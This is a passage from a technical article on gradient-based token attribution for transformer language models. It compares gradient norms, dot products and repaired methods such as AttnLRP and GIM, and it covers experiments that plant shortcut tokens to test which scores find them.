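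For a single logit, their method reduces to the ordinary L2 gradient norm. In an example from a Llama 3.2 model, they explain the prediction "liberal" by the word "Columbia" in the prompt and the prediction "conservative" by "the South". A large norm at "Columbia" means that the logit for "liberal" would change quickly if that embedding changed. It doesn't show that "Columbia" raised the logit, which is how most readers would take the explanation. Showing that would require a signed score or a test with the word replaced.

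### Choosing between L1 and L2

The L1 and L2 norms ranked tokens B and C differently in the four-dimensional example. In a real model they usually rank tokens almost the same way, because the embeddings have many more dimensions.

Suppose the d entries of a token's gradient look like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value of such a draw is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, and the average square is σ². For large d,

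‖g‖₁ ≈ dσ√(2/π) and ‖g‖₂ ≈ σ√d

so that

‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ ≈ √(2d/π)

The standard deviation σ cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio is nearly the same for tokens with large and small gradients, about 22 for d = 768 and 51 for d = 4,096. If it were the same for every token, the two norms would rank tokens identically. But it varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 percent at d = 768, so only tokens whose norms are within a few percent of each other are likely to change places between the two rankings.

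The rankings still agree if the entries follow some other distribution, as long as its shape is similar from token to token, but the ratio takes another value. With a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, the ratio at d = 768 is about 19.6.

The L1 and L2 norms can rank tokens differently when a few dimensions dominate the gradients of some tokens and not others. Suppose one token has 768 gradient entries drawn with standard deviation 1. Its L1 norm is about 613 and its L2 norm about 27.7. Another token has 767 entries with standard deviation 0.9 and one entry of 20. Its L1 norm is about 571 and its L2 norm about 32.0, so L1 ranks the first token higher and L2 the second. The large entry makes up 39 percent of the second token's sum of squares but only 3.5 percent of its L1 norm.

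Transformers do have unusual dimensions. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method for explaining transformers such as BERT, examined the learned weights that layer normalization applies to each dimension. In a few dimensions, the weight was at least three standard deviations from the average. The paper didn't measure whether gradients at the embeddings are concentrated in the same dimensions. Anyone can check this on their own model by computing both norms. Where the two rankings differ noticeably, a few dimensions are probably responsible.

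Authors seldom defend this choice, perhaps because it rarely matters much. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) uses the L1 norm as a simple and sufficiently effective measure. Its text describes summing a word's gradient over the embedding dimensions, but its formula takes absolute values first, which can give a very different score. The paper then divides each norm by the total for the sentence and calls the result a word's share of the contribution. These shares add up to 1, but they divide up the total sensitivity, whereas integrated gradients divides up the target.

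Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, study why language models give different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. They note that Yin and Neubig used the L1 norm in 2022 and that they take L2 instead, without arguing for the change. Their derivation does give a reason, though. They write h for the model's internal representation of a prompt and Δh for the difference between two prompts, and they bound the difference in the log probability of the next token by

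|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖₂ · ‖Δh‖₂

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, which pairs ‖Δh‖₂ with the L2 norm of the gradient. If we measured Δh by the largest change in any single coordinate instead, the matching gradient norm would be L1.

The bound can be very loose, since it is exact only if the difference between the prompts points along the gradient. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the linear change is on average about 3 percent of the bound. Liu and Chu found that the bound, averaged over layers, rises with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity among models of the same family. This doesn't tell us much about the gradient norm, because the bound also contains the distance between the prompts. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradient norm was lower in the later layers, while the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70. Liu and Chu also call the L2 norm a token's "overall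 contribution" to the log probability, which is a stronger claim than the inequality supports.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) uses the L2 norm to measure how much a token's position in the prompt affects the next-token prediction, whatever the token is. For models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, it averages the norm of the gradient of the predicted token's probability over 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens. Tokens near the start and end of a prompt often had more influence than those in the middle. The paper cites earlier work to justify the score and also compares it with the effect of blanking out tokens.

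An unsigned score is suited to measuring how much a token position matters across many prompts. If the token in position 40 raises the probability in half of the prompts and lowers it in the other half, its signed scores would cancel out in the average, although the position clearly matters. When the target is a probability, however, its gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, so prompts on which the model is nearly certain count for little in an average of raw norms.

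### Weighting sensitivity by the embedding

A gradient norm includes token A's derivative of 0.9 even though its embedding is zero in that dimension. To get a score that reflects the embedding the model received, some researchers use the product norm ‖g⊙x‖₂ or the absolute dot product |g·x|.

Modarressi and colleagues use the product norm, with the score of the true class as the target. To support multiplying the gradient by the input, they cite Kindermans and colleagues and two later comparisons in which this gave more faithful results. But Kindermans and colleagues' result is about sums of signed products, so it doesn't justify taking a norm.

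The product norm measures sensitivity to relative changes in the embedding entries. Suppose that each entry x_i changes by a fraction η_i of its own value, so that δ_i = η_i x_i. The target changes by η_1g_1x_1 + … + η_dg_dx_d. If the L2 norm of the fractions is at most ε, the largest possible change is ε‖g⊙x‖₂, by the same argument as before. If each fraction can be anything between −ε and ε, the largest change is ε times the sum of the absolute products. If the fractions must also be equal, the largest change is ε|g·x|. The table gives the results for token A with ε = 0.01.

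| Score | Changes to the embedding that it allows | Largest change in the target, token A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute entry of g | absolute changes add up to at most ε | 0.009 |
| L2 norm of g | a step of length at most ε | 0.0115 |
| L1 norm of g | each entry by up to ε | 0.020 |
| Product norm | fractional changes with an L2 norm of at most ε | 0.0073 |
| L1 norm of g⊙x | each entry by up to a fraction ε of its value | 0.012 |
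| Absolute dot product | all entries by the same fraction, at most ε | 0.002 |

There is some evidence that weighting the gradient by the embedding helps. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) compared the L1 norm of the gradient with the L1 norm of its product with the embedding. It tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, DeBERTa and BERT on four tasks, removing or masking the top-ranked tokens and measuring the damage to the model's output. The product did better in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but some of the gains were tiny. For BERT on a question-answering task, the average drop in confidence was 0.364 with the product and 0.360 with the gradient alone. With Llama 2, the gradient norm did worse than a random ranking on three of the four tasks.

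The absolute dot product is simpler to justify because it is the size of the estimated effect of shrinking the embedding to zero. Like the dot product, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. It ranks C first in the three-token example, which is the order a developer looking for any influential word would want. The ranking loses the sign, but the software has already computed g·x and can display its sign next to the score, whereas the product norm has no sign to display.

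The product norm also depends on the choice of axes, and by more than the earlier rotation of token A's vectors suggests. Changing the axes can give a single token any product norm from |g·x|/√d upwards without changing the model's output. For example, token A's dot product is 0.2. In one set of axes, its embedding is (1, 1, 1, 1) and its gradient is (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), so its product norm is 0.1. In another, they are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (10.2, −10, 0, 0), so its product norm is 14.3. Layer normalization has a separate weight for each dimension, so a transformer's axes aren't completely arbitrary, but that alone wouldn't make products along them a measure of importance.

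These choices also affect other work, because researchers sometimes use a gradient score as the standard for judging other methods. Modarressi and colleagues test attention-based explanations of BERT and treat the correlation between each explanation's token ranking and the product norm as a measure of faithfulness. On film reviews, the correlation is −0.11 for raw attention weights combined across layers and 0.77 for their own method. Abnar and Zuidema reported 0.14 for one attention-based method in 2020, using a sum of gradients as the standard and a smaller model. The same method gets −0.24 with the product norm and BERT. Both the standard and the model changed, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the reduction.

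### The length of the embedding

The absolute dot product is the product of three quantities:

|g·x| = ‖g‖₂ · ‖x‖₂ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. The product norm also grows with the length of the embedding. If the large derivatives don't tend to coincide with the large embedding entries, then

‖g⊙x‖₂ ≈ ‖g‖₂ · ‖x‖₂ / √d

and the product norm ranks tokens by gradient norm times embedding length. If two tokens have equally large gradients and one embedding is twice as long, that token gets about twice the score. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether a token ranks high because the target is sensitive to it or because its embedding is long.

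Abbasi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, who found that longer embeddings carry more information and tend to belong to rarer words. This gives some support to Sundararajan and colleagues' assumption that unimportant words have short embeddings. Li and colleagues had already noticed that embeddings alone contain information about importance. They scored each word by how far its embedding lay from the average embedding in the sentence, and the relevant sentiment words stood out. They thought that training pushes such words away from the others, so the method works only if the model learns its embeddings while training on the task.

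Abbasi and colleagues tested embedding length as a score. It doesn't depend on the gradient or the target, so a word gets the same score in every sentence and for every class. It still beat a random ranking in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and in 5 of them it beat both the gradient norm and the L1 norm of the product. For Llama 2 on film reviews, removing the tokens with the longest embeddings lowered the model's confidence by 0.299 on average, compared with 0.216 for the gradient norm, 0.236 for the product and 0.256 for a random ranking.

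It did badly elsewhere. With Llama 2 it was no better than random at finding the words that decide whether one sentence follows from another (0.420 against 0.421), and slightly worse than random on the question-answering task (0.272 against 0.284). It did best on judging how similar two sentences are, where it beat both gradient scores with all three models. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the paired sentences are short and often begin alike, and the words that distinguish them tend to be rarer ones near the end, which have longer embeddings.

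The full method, NormXLogit, multiplies each token's embedding length by a score that, unlike length, depends on the prediction. That score is the logit of the predicted class when the model's output layer is applied to the token's final internal representation. Multiplying by length gave better results than the logit alone in 8 of the 12 combinations, the same results in one and worse results in three. Length is therefore often a useful rough guide to which words carry information, but how useful it is depends on the task.

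Part of the advantage of the gradient-embedding product over the plain gradient norm may come from favoring rare words, which often matter for classification. That advantage could disappear on a task where common words such as "not" or "if" decide the answer. Reporting ‖g‖₂ and ‖x‖₂ separately for the top-ranked tokens would let a reader check whether the gradient or the embedding accounts for their high rank.

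## Why dot products can collapse in transformers

In a transformer, the dot product g·x can be close to zero for tokens that the prediction depends on. The problem may be the sum, since positive and negative products can cancel and lose information that a norm would keep. It may also be the gradient, in which case the same sum could work with a gradient computed differently. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by changing only the gradient and testing the scores again.

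### How much cancels

The cancellation ratio compares the dot product with the size it would have if nothing cancelled:

ratio = |g_1x_1 + … + g_dx_d| / (|g_1x_1| + … + |g_dx_d|)

The ratio is 1 when all the products have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. In the three-token example, it is 0.2/1.2 = 0.17 for token A, 1 for B and 1.1/1.3 = 0.85 for C.

Real embeddings have far more dimensions, and most of the total cancels even if the signs are random. If the products behave like the random normal draws in the comparison of L1 and L2, with standard deviation σ, then over d dimensions their absolute values add up to about 0.8σd, while the absolute value of their sum averages only about 0.8σ√d. The ratio of the second to the first is about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768 and 0.016 for d = 4,096.

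The ratio is also the relative error that can flip the dot product's sign in the worst case. If the absolute values of the products add up to 10 and the ratio is 0.036, the positive products add up to 5.18, the negative ones to −4.82, and the dot product is 0.36. If every positive product is 4 percent too large and every negative one 4 percent too small, the correct dot product is slightly negative. A smaller error of the same kind could swap two tokens in the ranking.

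Errors rarely line up like that, though. If each product is off by a random 4 percent, the errors partly cancel, and the dot product changes by only about 0.02. A low ratio doesn't show that the score is wrong, either, because the ratio depends on the choice of axes. Rotating token A's axes by 45 degrees raises its ratio from 0.17 to 1 but leaves the dot product at 0.2. Ordinary cancellation is therefore a weak explanation for bad scores. Layer normalization is a bigger problem for the dot product because it makes the products cancel more completely than random signs would.

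### An input whose length doesn't matter

Layer normalization rescales a vector inside a network so that its entries have a standard size. For one token's vector x, it computes

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(ε + Var(x))

and then applies a learned weight and offset to each dimension. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Multiply x by a positive number c. The numerator grows by a factor of c and, ignoring ε, so does the denominator, so y stays the same. If the token's whole embedding goes into layer normalization and nowhere else, the target f can't change either:

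f(cx) = f(x) for every c > 0

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

g·x = 0

For every token, the dot product of the embedding and its gradient is zero, whatever the text or target. The gradient needn't be zero, but it is always perpendicular to the embedding.

In a simple example with two-dimensional embeddings, the target is the first entry divided by the vector's length. The example omits the subtraction of the mean to keep the arithmetic short. For x = (3, 4), the target is 3/5 = 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096). Multiplying each entry by its gradient gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The gradient is correct, since halving the embedding leaves the target at 0.6, but the score is useless for ranking because every token gets zero.

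The same gradient is useful for estimating the effect of replacing a word. Replacing (3, 4) with (4, 3) raises the target from 0.6 to 0.8, and the estimated increase, g·(x′ − x), is 0.224. HotFlip's comparison of two words therefore still works with layer normalization, and so does the score g·(x − x̄), which measures from the average embedding. The zero vector is a particularly bad baseline here.

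Integrated gradients with a zero baseline has the same problem if it scales the whole embedding. Along the line from zero to x, the target stays constant except in a tiny region next to zero where ε matters. Evenly spaced steps would probably miss that region, although a developer who checked completeness would notice that the scores didn't add up to the change in the target.

Since f(cx) = f(x), the gradient at cx is 1/c times the gradient at x. Doubling the example's embedding to (6, 8) halves the gradient to (0.064, −0.048), and its L2 norm falls from 0.16 to 0.08. A token can therefore get a large gradient norm partly because its embedding is short. The product norm stays at 0.54, because the entries of x double while those of g halve. Weighting the gradient by the embedding removes this effect of scale in such a model, which is a better reason to use the product norm than the Taylor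 approximation is.

### Word and position in BERT

BERT comes close to meeting the condition. It adds three vectors for each token, a word embedding w, a position embedding p and a segment embedding s, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second sentence of the input. It normalizes the sum before the first layer. The derivative of the target is the same vector g for all three, so

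g·(w + p + s) = 0, and g·w = −(g·p + g·s)

Apart from the effect of ε, the word embedding's dot product with the gradient is the negative of the combined dot product for the position and segment embeddings. This is an inference from BERT's design, not a published result.

In the two-dimensional example, x = (3, 4) can be split into a word embedding (2, 1) and a position-plus-segment vector (1, 3). The word embedding scores 0.16 and the other vector scores −0.16. Removing the word embedding would leave (1, 3) and lower the target from 0.6 to 0.32, so the word's score has the right sign but is only about half the size of the actual fall of 0.28. The score measures how the word embedding affects the direction of the sum relative to the position-plus-segment vector, so the same word at another position would be measured against a different vector.

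If x is the whole sum of word, position and segment embeddings, every BERT token will score almost zero, and the ranking will depend on ε and rounding errors. The scores will be of ordinary size if x is the word embedding alone, so anyone reporting a dot product for BERT should say which vector they used. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, normally has no layer normalization at its input, so if this explanation is right, the dot product should work better there than in BERT.

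### The unnormalized route in Llama

The derivation is weaker for models such as Llama and GPT-2, which normalize the input to each attention and feed-forward block but add the block's output to the unnormalized input. This running sum, called the residual stream, carries the original embedding forward. Doubling an embedding therefore changes the target, because the embedding becomes larger relative to everything the layers add to it.

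Part of the problem remains. In Llama, a token's embedding x affects the target through the normalized copy that the first attention block reads and through the copy in the residual stream. The gradient g is the sum of one vector from each route. The vector from the normalized route is perpendicular to x, by the argument above, so only the residual route contributes to g·x. The token's score therefore leaves out the effect of any information that the first layer's attention moves from it to other tokens.

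In later layers, the normalization applies to the embedding plus everything added so far. The embedding's share of the score through that normalization is the negative of the added material's share, just as the word's score in BERT is the negative of the combined score of its position and segment. These are also inferences from the architecture. They predict that the dot product in Llama is distorted but not zero, and they don't establish how large the distortion is in a trained model.

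### Scores that should add up to the output

The nearest published result is about conservation, the requirement that the scores entering a layer add up to the same total as the scores leaving it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what gradient times input does to this total in each part of a transformer. For layer normalization they proved that

total at the input = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) × total at the output

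With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total relevance remains. This has been called a relevance collapse.

Ali and colleagues use the same algebra as the derivation above, but what it implies depends on which values the normalization averages over. Language models normally average over the d dimensions of a single token, so the total at the input is that token's dot product. Ali and colleagues describe averaging over the tokens of the sequence. In that case, the scores of different tokens cancel one another in each dimension, and a single token could still have a large score. Applying their formula to one token's dot product is therefore an inference, though a safe one for models that normalize each token separately.

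Attention breaks conservation in a different way. An attention head multiplies token vectors by weights that also depend on the tokens, so gradient times input counts the input twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an input X = 3, a query 4X = 12 and a key 5X = 15. The product of the query and key is 180, and it falls to zero if X becomes zero. The derivative of the product with respect to X is 120, so gradient times input estimates a fall of 120 × 3 = 360.

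Gradient times input gives the right total only if doubling the input doubles the output. Doubling the input to layer normalization leaves its output unchanged, so the total is zero. Doubling both factors of a product quadruples it, so the total is twice what it should be. A transformer alternates these two kinds of operation through dozens of layers, and the errors compound.

Ali and colleagues checked conservation on two trained models, one for film-review sentiment and one for handwritten digits, by plotting the sum of the scores against the output for many examples. With gradient times input, the sum tracked the output poorly, and on the digits the two were almost anticorrelated.

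### Treating the normalizer as a constant

Their repair keeps the dot product but treats the denominator of layer normalization and the attention weights as fixed numbers during the backward pass. Each operation is then linear, so gradient times input conserves the total, apart from the constants that some layers add. The change takes a few calls to detach(), a function that blocks gradients, and it doesn't affect the model's predictions. Computing the scores took 0.012 seconds per sentence, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient times input.

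In the two-dimensional example, the length 5 becomes a constant, so the target becomes x_1/5. The gradient is (0.2, 0) and the dot product is 0.6, which equals the full target. Splitting the input as before gives 0.4 for the word and 0.2 for the position and segment together, so both now contribute positively to the target.

To test the ranking, Ali and colleagues started with a sentence made entirely of "unknown word" tokens and restored the real tokens from highest score to lowest. A good ranking should raise the probability of the correct class quickly, so they measured the area under the probability curve. These are their results on four of the text datasets.

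| Dataset | Random order | Plain gradient times input | Attention weights constant | Normalizer constant | Both constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Emotion in tweets | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |

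Most of the gain comes from the normalizer, as the derivation would suggest. The plain dot product still did far better than a random order on all four datasets, so it hadn't collapsed in these models. The language models started from BERT's pretrained embeddings and were otherwise trained on each task.

The repaired score is no longer the derivative of the model, so it no longer estimates what happens when the embedding shrinks. In a model that normalizes its input, shrinking the embedding has no effect, so a score of zero is accurate. The repaired score instead measures how much each vector contributes to the output at its current scale. Edin and colleagues defend this kind of change with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier wouldn't save the prisoner, yet both are responsible.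 Someone who wants to know what a model would do without a particular word may still prefer a score that includes how the model compensates for its absence.

### AttnLRP

Attention weights determine which tokens the model attends to, but because the repaired score holds them constant, it gives tokens no credit for their effect on the weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) extends layer-wise relevance propagation so that credit also passes through the weights. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half the credit. For the softmax function that produces the weights, the method uses the ordinary gradient-times-input rule, which doesn't pass all the credit back to the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax over N inputs returns 1/N even when they are all zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs.

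In ReLU networks, layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that AttnLRP equals gradient times input computed with a modified backward pass. For a product z = ab, the program adds two halves of ab and blocks the gradient through one of them. The value of z stays the same but the gradient halves, so a receives half of z's score. On BERT-base, this method was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original layer-by-layer software.

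AttnLRP's official software library, LXT, now also offers the gradient version. Its documentation page "How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?" explains the changes, which affect only the activation functions, attention and normalization. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. SiLU(1) is 0.731, but its derivative there is 0.928, so gradient times input would pass on too much credit. LXT replaces the derivative with output divided by input, which is 0.731. It then multiplies the modified gradient by the embedding and adds up the dimensions, so the token's score is still a dot product.

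This makes AttnLRP a good test of whether the sum or the gradient causes the problem. Arras and colleagues ran it on 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose a singular or plural verb. The target was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and a good score should rank the verb's subject near the top. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The gradient norm in the table is whichever of L1 and squared L2 did better. The "constants" column shows results with the attention weights and the normalizer held fixed, as in Ali and colleagues' method.

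| Model | Random | Gradient norm | Plain dot product | Dot product, constants | Dot product, AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.149 | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.637 | 0.705 |
| BERT-large | 0.149 | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.521 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.360 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.706 | 0.634 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.360 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.754 | 0.658 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.326 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.533 | 0.814 |
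| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.326 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.622 | 0.764 |

Results on BERT and Llama are the strongest evidence that the problem is mainly in the gradient rather than the sum. On BERT, the norm of the ordinary gradient did more than twice as well as the dot product, but with AttnLRP's gradient the dot product matched the norm. On Llama, the norm of the ordinary gradient was about as good as a random ranking, and the dot product was only slightly better. Changing the gradient roughly doubled the dot product's result there.

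The test counts only the subject as correct, although a word such as "these" can also show a model that a noun is plural. Two of AttnLRP's developers, Lapuschkin and Samek, also worked on this comparison, but their method didn't score best on every model. On GPT-2, holding the attention weights constant worked better than AttnLRP. ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit among the model's components without using gradients, did better still (0.808 on the small model). These results contradict the claim on LXT's front page that AttnLRP outperforms decomposition-based methods. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain the differences between model families.

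The half-and-half rule also makes the scores depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. Suppose the output is abc. If the program computes ab first and then multiplies by c, c gets half the credit and a and b get a quarter each. If it computes bc first, a gets half. The function and its ordinary gradient are the same in both cases.

### GIM

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method by Edin and colleagues, combines two of these repairs with a new one. It holds the normalizer constant, as Ali and colleagues do. It also halves the gradient at products, as AttnLRP does, where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and inside the feed-forward blocks.

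The new part deals with a weakness of softmax. Suppose an attention head gives weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the score of one of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, which holds the same value, so the output barely changes. Lowering both would change it a lot. Write s_j for the weight on token j and G_j for the derivative of the target with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the token's attention score, before softmax, is

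s_j Σ_k s_k (G_j − G_k)

If the tokens with large weights all have the same G, every term is close to zero, so the gradient vanishes for the tokens that matter. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the weight more evenly. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and G equal to the values, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the first token instead of zero.

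The study tested token scores on seven instruction-tuned language models and six datasets, using comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). Its plain version subtracts the embedding of a space from the token embedding x before multiplying by the gradient, so the baseline is a real token instead of the zero vector. The results here are for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The study gives no AttnLRP result for the Gemma models.

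| Model | Comprehensiveness: plain | AttnLRP | GIM | Sufficiency: plain | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | – | 0.42 | 0.47 | – | −0.01 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.06 | – | 0.39 | 0.40 | – | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
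| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Both repaired methods, GIM and AttnLRP, beat the plain score on every model. On the Gemma models, removing what the plain score ranked as important had almost no effect. GIM and AttnLRP performed similarly, which is unsurprising given how much they share.

The repairs work much better together than alone. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the plain score's comprehensiveness for the 3-billion-parameter Llama was 0.45. Holding the normalizer constant left it at 0.45 and halving the products raised it to 0.48, but full GIM reached 0.72. For the larger Qwen model, holding the normalizer constant lowered comprehensiveness from 0.57 to 0.43. In Ali and colleagues' results, by contrast, this repair alone gave most of the gain. The repairs may work better together because,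 once the normalizer stops removing credit, the double counting at products builds up over many layers, so both need correcting.

The softmax change adds less. On FEVER, removing it from GIM raised comprehensiveness from 0.51 to 0.62 for the smaller Qwen model and changed it by at most 0.03 in either direction for the other models. Edin and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others', but couldn't show that this caused its result. They also say they can't be sure that the gains elsewhere come from correcting self-repair, since a higher temperature changes the backward pass in other ways. Comprehensiveness is measured by removing many tokens at once, which favors a method designed to estimate the effect of joint removal.

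## Which score finds words planted as deciding evidence

In the movie-review sentence containing "eastwood", the L2 norm of the gradient ranked the name first and the dot product ranked it last. Both rankings could be right, because if the name strongly lowered the model's score for the class it predicted, its gradient could be large and its dot product negative. LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, also ranked the name last. But nobody knows how the classifier used the name, so the example can't show which score is better. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by training classifiers on text in which they had planted the deciding tokens.

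### Planting a shortcut

They used three datasets, each with two labels. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average, and IMDB contains whole reviews about ten times as long. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9 percent of them toxic, and a single toxic phrase is enough to make a comment toxic. To make a planted example, they copied a text from the dataset, inserted made-up tokens at random positions and set the label by a rule, so a positive review could get a negative label. The planted examples made each dataset 20 percent larger.

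There were three kinds of rule:

- Single token: the token #0 means label 0, and the token #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 fix the label only if another special token also appears in the text.
- Ordered pair: both #0 and #1 appear, and the one that comes first gives the label.

For the two-token rules, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary examples and left the label unchanged, so a model couldn't treat a strange token alone as a sign that the rule applied. Real shortcuts also often depend on more than one token. In a review that ends "3 out of 10", the "3" means little without the words after it.

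The planted tokens are a fair answer key only if the model uses them. To check this, Bastings and colleagues tested the models trained on the modified data on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Across the nine combinations of dataset and rule, the lowest accuracy was 99.7 percent for BERT and 99.8 percent for a bidirectional LSTM. Models trained on the original data got 50 percent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts could have predicted the label. Planting the shortcuts lowered average accuracy on the unmodified test sets by at most 0.6 points. The results were very similar when they repeated the experiment with test texts in which the planted label always contradicted the original one.

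Precision at k is the share of the planted tokens that rank in the top k, with k = 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. Rank is the position of the lowest-placed planted token. Both are averages over the test texts. If a text has two planted tokens and a score puts them first and ninth, precision is 0.5 and rank is 9. A score that always puts the planted tokens first has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of k. For signed scores, Bastings and colleagues set the signs so that a positive score means the token supports the predicted label.

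### BERT and the LSTM

The table shows precision at k for three reductions, where g is the gradient, as before. The signed means use the logit as the target.

| Dataset | Rule | BERT: L2 norm of g | BERT: dot product | BERT: signed mean of g | LSTM: L2 norm of g | LSTM: dot product | LSTM: signed mean of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
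| SST2 | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| SST2 | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| IMDB | Single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| IMDB | Token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| IMDB | Ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Toxicity | Single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
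| Toxicity | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

On BERT, the L2 norm was nearly perfect. Its mean rank was 1 for single tokens and 2 for pairs on all three datasets, which is the best possible. The L1 norm matched the L2 norm's precision to two decimal places in all nine rows. The dot product's precision ranged from 0.29 to 0.59, much better than a random order, which never exceeded 0.10 in the LSTM experiments, but a developer relying on it would miss the shortcut about half the time.

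When the dot product failed to rank the planted token first on BERT, it usually ranked it last or close to last. With a single planted token in SST2, it ranked the token first in 29 percent of the sentences, but the token's mean rank was 17, so its average rank in the other 71 percent must have been about 23.5. The sentences average about 20 tokens, or about 23 with the planted token and the markers that BERT adds at each end. The same calculation for IMDB gives an average rank of about 257. Those reviews average roughly 240 tokens, judging by the mean rank of 120 that a random order gave on the LSTM, and BERT's versions are probably a little longer because it splits rare words into pieces.

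The token ranked last normally has the most negative score, so the planted token seems to have had an extreme dot product in most of the reviews, but often with the wrong sign. If so, the absolute dot product |g·x| might have done much better, but Bastings and colleagues didn't test it. The pattern is less clear on Toxicity, where the comments vary more in length.

On the LSTM, the dot product beat the L2 norm in seven of the nine rows and tied in one. It found the planted token every time under the single-token rule. The norm's precision was between 0.50 and 0.56 on all six two-token rules, so on average only about one of the two planted tokens was in the top two. The other was often far down the ranking, since the norm's mean rank on these rules ranged from 11 to 50.

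Two of the LSTM rows show why mean rank is useful alongside precision. For single tokens in Toxicity, the L2 norm has a precision of 0.37 but a mean rank of 2, so a developer checking the top few words would usually have seen the planted one. For the token-in-context rule in IMDB, the dot product's precision of 0.35 is not far below the norm's 0.50, but its mean rank is 212, compared with the norm's 22. That is worse than the 161 for a random order, so the dot product probably gave one of the two tokens a strongly negative score.

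Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged. They didn't test this, and it would explain only the norm's better results on BERT. The layer-normalization argument predicts the dot product's better results on the LSTM, since LSTMs normally don't apply layer normalization to their input.

On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as the plain dot product in all nine rows, whether it averaged 100 gradients or 1,000. With a baseline built from BERT's mask token and the logit as the target, precision rose to between 0.47 and 0.99, but it matched the gradient norm only for single tokens in IMDB. LIME did better than either, at 0.59 to 1.00 on BERT, using 3,000 masked copies of each text and a special "unknown word" token as the mask. The gradient norm still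 beat LIME on every two-token rule, using one forward and one backward pass.

### A mean that should be zero

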